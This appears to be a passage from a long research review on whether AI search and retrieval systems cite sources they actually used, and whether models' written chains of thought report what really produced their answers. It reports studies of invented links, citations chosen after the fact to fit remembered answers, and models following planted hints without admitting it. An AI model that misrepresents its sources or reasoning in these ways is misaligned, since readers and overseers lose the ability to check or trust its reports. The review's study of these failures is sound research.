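| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
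| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% |

GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku took 13% and 32%. When someone asked why they should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog and reproduced one of its sentences almost word for word. The citation received the highest score for fidelity and the lowest for suitability.

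Seo and colleagues call this pattern a trade-off. The rankings of all ten models on the two measures have a correlation of about −0.85, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. But models from the same provider tend to score alike, so this is closer to a comparison of five providers than of ten models. One score can also improve without the other getting much worse. Of Perplexity's two models, Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half as many fidelity failures as Sonar, and its suitability was only slightly worse.

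Part of the difference in fidelity may come from how Seo and colleagues extracted the passages. Anthropic and Google mark the cited text themselves. For the other three providers, the researchers took two sentences around each citation, which could include words the source was never meant to support. They also warn that the rankings could reverse within months as providers update their systems.

None of the three scores measures truth. Grok 4.1 correctly described the structure of an image-recognition program but cited a tutorial that lacks those details, and the citation failed on both fidelity and suitability. When asked how much vitamin A is in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but the fidelity of their citations varied. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and had no fidelity failures on that question, while Google's and Perplexity's cited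 marketing blogs and failed 80% to 100% of the time.

Suitability comes closest to measuring truth, because official medical pages are presumably right more often than blogs. But the score depends only on the subject and the type of publisher, so a blog post by a specialist scores as badly as one by a supplement seller. Seo and colleagues did not measure how often unsuitable pages were wrong, so readers can't tell how much to discount them.

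In its abstract, the study also warns that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, while in its introduction the figure is up to 90%. Neither description matches the detailed results, which concern responses, not users. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of responses contained at least one citation that failed on any of the three scores. Long answers with many citations inflate this number. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed on fidelity, but it gave about 13 per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such failure.

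### Links to pages that never existed

CiteTrace leaves out citations whose pages the researchers could not download, since there was nothing to compare with the answer. Some of those pages may never have existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited links worked. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page.

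Across ten systems from 2024 and 2025, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% appeared to be invented. The "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long reports, had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. Its reports averaged 113 links, or about 15 invented links each. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of only 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain so many. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and real pages missing from it would inflate the rate of invented links.

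Invented references have spread to academic writing too. Rao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sakai and colleagues that found more than ten times as many invented references in computational linguistics papers from 2025 as in those from 2024.

Dead links are relatively easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. But the tool checks only that a page exists, so *Luther v. Locke* would pass. A model could also replace an invented link with a working one that has nothing to do with the claim.

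### Correct answers with unsupported claims

Few audits check both the answer and its citations. The AI startup Oumi checked both for Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. It used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and a specialised model to judge whether the cited excerpts supported each claim in the overview.

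Of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The remaining correct overviews, 52% of the total, each contained at least one unsupported claim. "Correct" refers only to the answer to the question, so an unsupported extra detail in a correct overview could be true or false. Some unsupported claims may have support elsewhere on the cited page, because Oumi compared them only with the excerpts that Google linked to.

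The breakdown by claim covers all four combinations of a right or wrong overview with a supported or unsupported claim:

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| In correct overviews | 63% | 29% |
| In incorrect overviews | 4% | 4% |

About half of the claims in wrong overviews had support, compared with about 68% in correct ones. Even this table does not show how many false claims had support, because a wrong overview can contain several true claims alongside the false one. Webb also divides the correct overviews into fully supported and partly unsupported, but does not divide the wrong ones this way.

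In some cases, a cited source supports a false claim. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article, describes an overview that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986. One of the cited sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so it both supported and contradicted the answer. In another case, a BBC podcast host published a blog post ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's overview repeated the claim and cited his victory.

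Oumi ran the test twice, before and after Google moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On the 158 questions that it could compare, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%. The share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the product had improved, while someone who wanted to check its answers would find that it had become worse. (The New York Times article reports that the share of correct answers with incomplete support rose from 37% to 56%. In Oumi's own results, those are shares of all 158 overviews. Among correct ones, the rise was from about 42% to 60%.)

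Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The objection about errors matters more for measuring accuracy than for measuring support, because checking whether a source supports a claim does not require SimpleQA's reference answers.

### A correlation of 0.45

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.45 between correctness and support. The study tested systems that answer a question and cite one paragraph from Wikipedia. An answer counted as correct if it matched a reference answer, and as supported if most of five human raters agreed that the paragraph backed it.

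The figure compares systems by their overall scores. Systems with more correct answers tended to have somewhat more supported ones, but the figure doesn't show how likely a particular supported answer is to be correct. Correlations across systems and across individual answers can differ a lot. In the same study, an automatic entailment check correlated with the raters' judgments of support at 0.96 across systems, but much less closely on individual answers.

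The measure of correctness was also crude. Bohnet and colleagues examined cases where the two measures disagreed and found answers worded differently from the reference, outdated references, and questions with more than one valid answer. The correlation between support and actual truth could therefore be quite different from 0.45.

Comparing two of their systems is more informative than the correlation. Both systems read the same 50 paragraphs and matched the reference answer 53.3% of the time. One always cited the paragraph its search had ranked first, and raters judged 51.0% of its answers to be supported. The other cited the highest-ranked paragraph that contained the words of its answer, and raters judged 63.3% of its answers to be supported. The extra 12 points came entirely from choosing a citation to fit an answer the system had already written.

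## Citations to sources the model did not use

The better of Bohnet and colleagues' two systems chose a citation to fit an answer it had already produced. This improves support but doesn't show where the answer came from. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved pages contains the answer, Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. It may have taken the name from the page, or it may have recalled it from training and then picked a page that contains it.

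### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) uses the Berlin example to distinguish two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. It is faithful if it is correct and the document causally influenced the claim. If the model recalled "Berlin" and then cited the page, the citation is post-rationalised, meaning that it is correct but not faithful. If the model instead cited a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

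Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish sources that corroborate a claim from sources that contributed to it. Corroboration depends only on the source and the claim, so a citation supports a sentence equally well whichever model wrote it. Contribution also depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues define a training document as contributing to an answer if a model trained without it would have answered differently. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed if the model would otherwise have answered only "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length. Contribution is much easier to test for retrieved passages, because the test doesn't require retraining the model.

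According to Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation should meet two conditions. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or at least how the model reaches it. Adding irrelevant text should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Researchers have since based an experiment on each condition.

Without such an experiment, a faithfulness score probably measures something else. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition to grade reports on companies' environmental and social records, but describes no test that changes a document. One system scored 0.802 for faithfulness and 0.793 for correctness. Under the definition, faithfulness cannot score higher than correctness, because every faithful citation is also correct.

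### Planting a few words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant text on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer into a passage it had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage as a third source.

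The model cited the planted passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage came from an unrelated question, as in this example, and in 57% (273 of 476) when it was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited.

The 57% figure is how often one model, Command R+, cited a doctored passage in the condition where it did so most. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 57% of citations" lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a figure for current RAG systems, though it is not a share of ordinary citations. The figure comes from 273 of 476 cases, which exclude those where the original phrase did not reappear in the second answer. The 273 cases are 39% of the 702 passages of this kind that the researchers planted. Command R+ also cited an average of three documents for each statement, so it could add the planted passage without dropping a real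 source.

### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original citation to cite the planted passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had not mentioned Ledger or the film. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

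In the main version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original study lacked. They subtracted the rate at which the model would cite the same passage with nothing planted in it. In the main version this rate is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, and because they ran the model without randomness, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim.

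The control made a large difference in another version, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They counted a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer. With nothing planted, the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model already cited. Planting the words lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, which would have looked like widespread post-rationalisation without the control.

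The control can't explain why Khan and Bhuyan's rates are so far below 57%, since it is zero in the main version. The studies differ in the model, the number of citations allowed and how the researchers chose the phrase to plant. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, including those whose wording changed in the second answer. Neither study shows how much each difference matters. The low rate on RAGTruth, with the same model and prompt, shows that the documents matter too.

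A citation that moves to the passage with the planted words is good evidence that the model chose it by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and matched words only when choosing what to cite. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable interpretation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the passage it cited did contain the words of the answer.

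### Training that rewards correct answers

Developers now train many search agents by rewarding final answers that match a known correct one. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also improves citations, using three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The table shows the share of claims whose citation moved to the planted passage.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
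|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents cited significantly more faithfully than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan would probably have noticed if training had halved the rate on Natural Questions or HAGRID, but they could easily have missed a drop from 14% to 11%.

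The result makes sense because the reward does not depend on citations, so an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets full marks. But the test also differed from the agents' usual setting, since their developers had trained them to search repeatedly and Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The agents might cite differently when they can choose their own sources.

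Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would probably teach the model to ignore stray phrases, but it might not teach it to take its answers from the documents. A model that answers from memory could pass the test by always citing the most relevant article.

### Changing a date and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the other condition, that changing a cited document should change the answer. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it gave the original number, they classed the claim as coming from memory. They discarded answers that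 gave neither.

For example, they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in every passage. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of the passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that it came out on June 29, 1967.

The main test used 800 questions and six small open models. The table shows the share of claims that came from memory, then how often each kind of claim had a citation.

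| Model | Claims from memory | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited sources about equally often in both cases, so a citation is almost no evidence of whether the model used the passages.

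The share of claims that a model makes from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, instead of the usual 18 to 40, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 13.3% to 8.5%. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject a nineteenth-century date for the iPhone, so the test partly measures resistance to false evidence. Tests with the smallest date changes come closest to measuring ordinary use.

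Even then, the test shows only whether the model follows the passages or its memory when the two conflict. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. A model can therefore take an answer from the document even when it could produce that answer from memory. When the passages and memory agree, both may contribute.

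An early version of the test overstated the problem. Abbas and colleagues had changed dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The test then counted that year as recalled from memory. Fixing this lowered the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### What the entailment checks missed

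Abbas and colleagues also tried to use an entailment check to identify claims from memory. They measured how often the check scored a claim from the passages higher than a claim from memory. Chance would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models. Three other entailment checks did no better overall.

They attribute this to how the model chooses citations. When it answers from memory, it picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support finds nothing wrong. That is true in ordinary use, where the passages rarely contradict the model's memory.

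But it doesn't explain the results of this experiment, because the check used the altered passages. Every passage about *Smokey and the Bandit* gave the year as 1952, so none of them supported the answer "1977". None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim, while 96.5% of its cited claims from the passages did. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment check gave the claims from memory a slightly higher average score, so it also failed at its own task of detecting unsupported claims.

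Other methods did better. The best compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored 0.79 on average. But this comparison mostly identifies facts the model already knew, whether or not it recalled them when it answered. At most 45% of the claims the method flagged had come from memory, so a system that used it to label citations would flag more good citations than bad ones.

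### A model that reported the date and disputed it

Qwen2.5-14B flagged possible errors in its sources in 140 cases, about a quarter of its results, which the researchers had not planned for. Qwen2.5-7B did so once. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered date of December 20, 2029, cited two passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error in the source.

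The 14-billion-parameter model still produced objections in 43 cases when the researchers moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, so this behaviour did not depend on absurd dates.

Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, because they report the altered date. If they were left out, the share of the model's claims that came from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. Either figure is defensible, since the model drew on both sources and kept them separate. Such answers are probably the most useful ones available to a reader, because they give the document's contents accurately, with a warning that the document may be wrong.

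People found such answers hard to classify. Three graduate students, who could see the altered passages but not the automatic labels, judged whether 120 of this model's answers came from the passages or from memory. Their majority verdict disagreed with the automatic label on 20 answers. Of these, 18 gave the altered value but were attributed to memory by the students, and 15 of the 18 also included an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the students mistook plainly false answers for the model's own errors, even though the answers reproduced the passages accurately. If so, the students were judging whether the model had used a passage by whether its answer was true.

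### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that produces a citation. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a passage that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant passage. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, one component at a time. After each swap, they measured how far the model's preference had shifted between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

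Early in the process, the model matched "Uganda" in the passage with "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the signal at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, although the question had the same wording in both runs. Many later components also contributed to the decision. The signal at the answer itself was not among the most important, as it should have been if the model had cited the passage because it took the answer from there.

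The researchers could also change how often the model cited without much affecting its answers. Strengthening some components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening others removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant passages but slightly reduced accuracy. This suggests that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes. The reliance on matching names could explain why a few planted words attract a citation. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with short passages and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they can't show how much the two processes overlap.

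Features unrelated to content also affect citations in larger systems. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, took 113 pairs of web pages in which both pages appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, and had GPT-5.4 answer from otherwise identical search results. The structured version received an average of 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version. In one pair about passport rules, the prose version received no citations and the structured version received three or four.

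Selvam and Ghosh claim only that the model cited the structured pages more, not that it relied on them more. When they reran the same input, whether the model cited a page changed 15% of the time. Anyone who tests such a system by altering one document may therefore mistake random variation for an effect unless they repeat the test several times.

### Who needs to know what the model used

If a cited page is reliable and supports the claim, a reader who opens it has good grounds to believe the claim, whether or not the model used the page. People also cite sources they didn't get a claim from. A doctor may remember a dose, look it up to make sure, and cite the page that confirms it. If the model's memory and the page are independent, their agreement may be better evidence than an answer copied from the page, though a match found after a long search is weaker evidence.

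Whether a model used the source it cites matters to readers who can't easily check the page. Wallat and colleagues point to legal and medical documents, which can be too complex for a quick comparison. Readers may trust an answer because it appears to come from a respected source. An earlier version of their study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), proposes that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave out the citation. Leaving it out would be more honest about the answer's origin, but readers would lose a page they could have used to check the claim. A label such as "recalled from training; this page agrees" would avoid that loss, if developers had a reliable way to tell when it applied.

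Auditors have a stronger reason to care whether a model used the sources it cites. Suppose an auditor checks 100 answers about well-known regulations and finds that every citation supports its claim. If the model answered from memory, the audit shows little about how well the model reads documents, and the result may not hold for a regulation published next month.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a similar problem in legal decisions, where a model cites a real and accurate legal authority but its verdict does not depend on it. A lawyer could prove that the authority does not apply to the case and still get the same verdict from the model.

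*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes measuring a document's influence by removing it:

influence = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

In one example, an AI system makes a regulatory compliance decision and cites paragraph 7 of a document. The citation counts as valid only if removing paragraph 7 changes the decision. This standard helps show what a decision depends on, but it can miss a source the model used. If another passage contains the same rule, or the model remembers it, the decision may stay the same without paragraph 7. Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time was a poor way to identify claims from memory, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 across their six models, where 0.5 is chance.

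Replacing the information is more revealing, because the model's memory and the source then give different answers. It also resembles what happens when someone corrects a document. Suppose an agency moves a deadline from 2027 to 2030 and updates its website. A system that takes the date from the page will give the new deadline, while one that relies on memory may give the old one and cite the updated page. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old date in 4.6% of claims and Qwen2.5-14B in 8.5%. The rate should be lower for private documents that were not in a model's training data, such as a company's leave policy. An organisation can measure its own rate by changing a few figures in a test copy of its documents and asking the system the same questions again.

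## Stated reasoning, actual reasoning and correct answers

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can differ from how the model actually reached its answer, just as a citation can differ from where a claim actually came from.

When a claim is the final answer in a chain of reasoning, a check for support compares it with the reasoning steps instead of a source. The steps may support the answer, the answer may be true, and the steps may accurately describe what produced the answer (process faithfulness). Any one of these can hold without the other two.

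### One candle, eight combinations

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) quotes a problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic questions. A candle melts by 2 centimetres every hour. How much shorter will it be after burning from 1:00 PM to 5:00 PM? The answer is 8 centimetres. Some prompts could also contain a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is 8".

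| What the model writes | What produced the answer | Supported | True | Process faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours at 2 cm an hour, so 8 | That calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 hours at 2 cm an hour, so 8 | A hint of 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 hours at 2 cm an hour, so 10 | Miscounting the hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 hours at 2 cm an hour, so 10 | A hint of 10 | Yes | No | No |
| The professor says 8, so 8 | A hint of 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
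| 5 hours at 2 cm an hour, so 8 | A correct calculation, left unwritten | No | Yes | No |
| The professor says 10, so 10 | A hint of 10 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 hours at 2 cm an hour, so 10 | A hint of 10 | No | No | No |

The top two rows contain the same text. A teacher would be right to give both full marks, because the argument is valid wherever it came from. But we can expect only one of the models to solve the next problem without a hint.

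In the third row, the steps support a false answer, because the candle burned for four hours, not five. An argument is sound if its steps are correct and support the conclusion, and the conclusion of a sound argument is always true.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives a real example of the second row. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered E to a multiple-choice maths question. When the prompt hinted at the right answer, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint.

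### Unsupported steps and right answers

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) measured how often models reasoning from a supplied text reach the right answer despite unsupported steps. Ten models answered questions that required them to combine facts from Wikipedia passages or draw conclusions from exam texts. Human annotators then judged whether the text stated or logically implied each of the 2,044 steps in 437 reasoning chains. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

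GRACE measures support, which Pham and colleagues call "context faithfulness". They distinguish it from process faithfulness because a step can accurately report what the model was doing and still contradict the document. The 49.5% figure therefore doesn't show that the models misreported their reasoning.

It doesn't show that half of these chains depended on falsehoods either. GRACE fails any step that brings in a fact from outside the text, even a true one, so some of the chains may contain nothing false. Other errors may not affect the answer, as when a model rejects a wrong option for a bad reason. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. The rate for ordinary chains could be quite different, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which automatic graders had disagreed.

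Sometimes the model corrects an error without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes chains in which one step contains a mistake and the later steps continue as if the model had never made it. A reader who followed the written steps would reach a different answer. The chain in the candle problem that counts five hours and still answers 8 is an example.

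### Planting a hint

To test whether a chain of thought reports what produced the answer, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. One way is to ask a question twice, once with a hint in the prompt and once without. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their prompts contained suggested answers or misleading patterns, such as the ordering of multiple-choice options. The models often followed these cues but gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

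Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. It also depended on the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that gave the user's opinion.

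These percentages are less exact than they look. In related work, Young applied three methods of classifying acknowledgements to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

Correct answers that a model took from hints may be especially hard to spot. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

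The test can detect only the influence that the researchers planted. Written reasoning that acknowledges a professor's suggestion may leave out other influences that nobody tested. The written steps can also help produce the answer even when they omit a hint. For example, a hint of 8 might lead a model to recount the hours, find a real mistake and reach its answer through the calculation it writes. Angdembay and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who found that hints can affect answers through the written reasoning even when the text doesn't mention them.

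### Removing and corrupting steps

Another approach is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues developed several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased the steps, or replaced them with meaningless filler. If a model gives the same answer after all these changes, the answer apparently didn't depend on the chain.

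But a model may not need to write out its reasoning, even when what it writes is accurate. Any current model can solve the candle problem without writing anything. If it writes out its calculation anyway, a test based on removing the text will count that accurate account as unfaithful. According to Angdembay and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a 2024 re-examination of the measure, showed that a model's score on this kind of test largely tracks how accurate its answers are.

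Angdembay and colleagues compared a test of this kind with human judgements. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the model's reasoning process. For each chain, the test removes one step at a time and calculates:

score = average of | P(answer | full chain) − P(answer | chain without that step) |

A high score is supposed to indicate process faithfulness, because it means the answer depends on the steps. But among chains with correct answers, those that people had labelled faithful averaged 0.230, while those labelled as after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405. On this evidence, a user who relied on the test would do worse than someone who guessed. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem can work out a missing step again, while a model that wrote an argument to fit an answer depends on the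 exact text.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) used a simpler version on 100 GSM8K problems. It counts a chain of reasoning as faithful if the model gives a different answer when told to reply with only a number. Mehta also had models write several chains for each problem and choose the most common answer. With five chains instead of one, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its faithfulness score fell slightly, from 0.540 to 0.510. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%, and its faithfulness score rose from 0.270 to 0.891.

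The second result is hard to believe because the score is the share of individual chains that pass, and writing more chains should not change that share much. A measurement problem seems more likely than a sudden improvement in the reasoning. The score also counts a chain as faithful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### From prompt to answer, through the text or around it

Both kinds of test assume that information should pass from the prompt to the chain of thought, and from the chain to the answer. If some of it goes straight from the prompt to the answer, the chain leaves something out. As *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, Turpin and colleagues in effect compared cases with similar chains but different answers, so something other than the chain must have affected the answer.

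Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this picture into three conditions. For a prompt P, a chain C and an answer A, they require:

- Sufficiency: the uncertainty about the answer given the chain, H(A | C), is low. "I thought carefully about the candle" fails, because nobody could work out the answer from it.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A hint that changes the answer but leaves no trace in the chain breaks this condition.
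- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain of reasoning can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Llama's derivation of the hinted answer B was sufficient, since a reader could get B from it, but this doesn't show that the model needed it.

Jia and colleagues tested several measures of these conditions on two models. When a hint had changed its answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Most of the measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but one that hid the chain while the model answered reversed the ranking, much like the step-removal test.

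Wang and colleagues studied why a model would learn to ignore its own steps. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, with examples such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model could get every answer right by calculating it either from the middle step or directly from the start, and its output would look the same. To tell which method a model used, the researchers replaced the first number in the middle step with a random one. Models trained on clean examples calculated their answers from the altered step. When too many middle steps in the training data were wrong, the models learned to skip them and answer from the start. Large models also learn from text that contains incorrect steps, so something similar may happen to them, but this experiment can't establish that.

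### When the answer starts to depend on the chain

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the chain matters more on harder problems. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its chain, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. In the candle problem, they might change "4 hours" to "7 hours". The model could ignore the change and answer 8, point out the mistake and answer 8, or use the wrong number and answer 14.

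The table shows how often three models followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer. MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Part of this difference could come from the kind of corruption, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in GSM8K and arguments in the other two. But when they changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems too, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Error rates also varied between MMLU subjects with the same format, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

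Whether a problem is hard depends on the model. Gemma solved 86.5% of the GSM8K problems and mostly ignored the corrupted steps, which suggests that it could solve them without the written steps. The DeepSeek model was an exception. It rarely followed errors on any of the tests, perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work.

Jia and Mu can't say how often models noticed the errors, because the grader classed between 4% and 89% of the successful recoveries as silently ignoring the mistake under four sets of instructions. The automatic labels were also less reliable for harder tasks. On a random sample, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, but the order of the three tests stayed the same.

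The experiment shows whether the text affects the answer, not whether the text describes the model's internal computation. Jia and Mu acknowledge that a model could solve an easy problem internally and then give an accurate account of how it did so, even though its answer doesn't depend on that account.

### Process faithfulness and correct answers

It would be convenient if chains that report the real reasoning also tended to end in right answers. The human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, which cover 1,303 chains by four models, suggest that they do:

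| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Labelled unfaithful | 107 | 233 |

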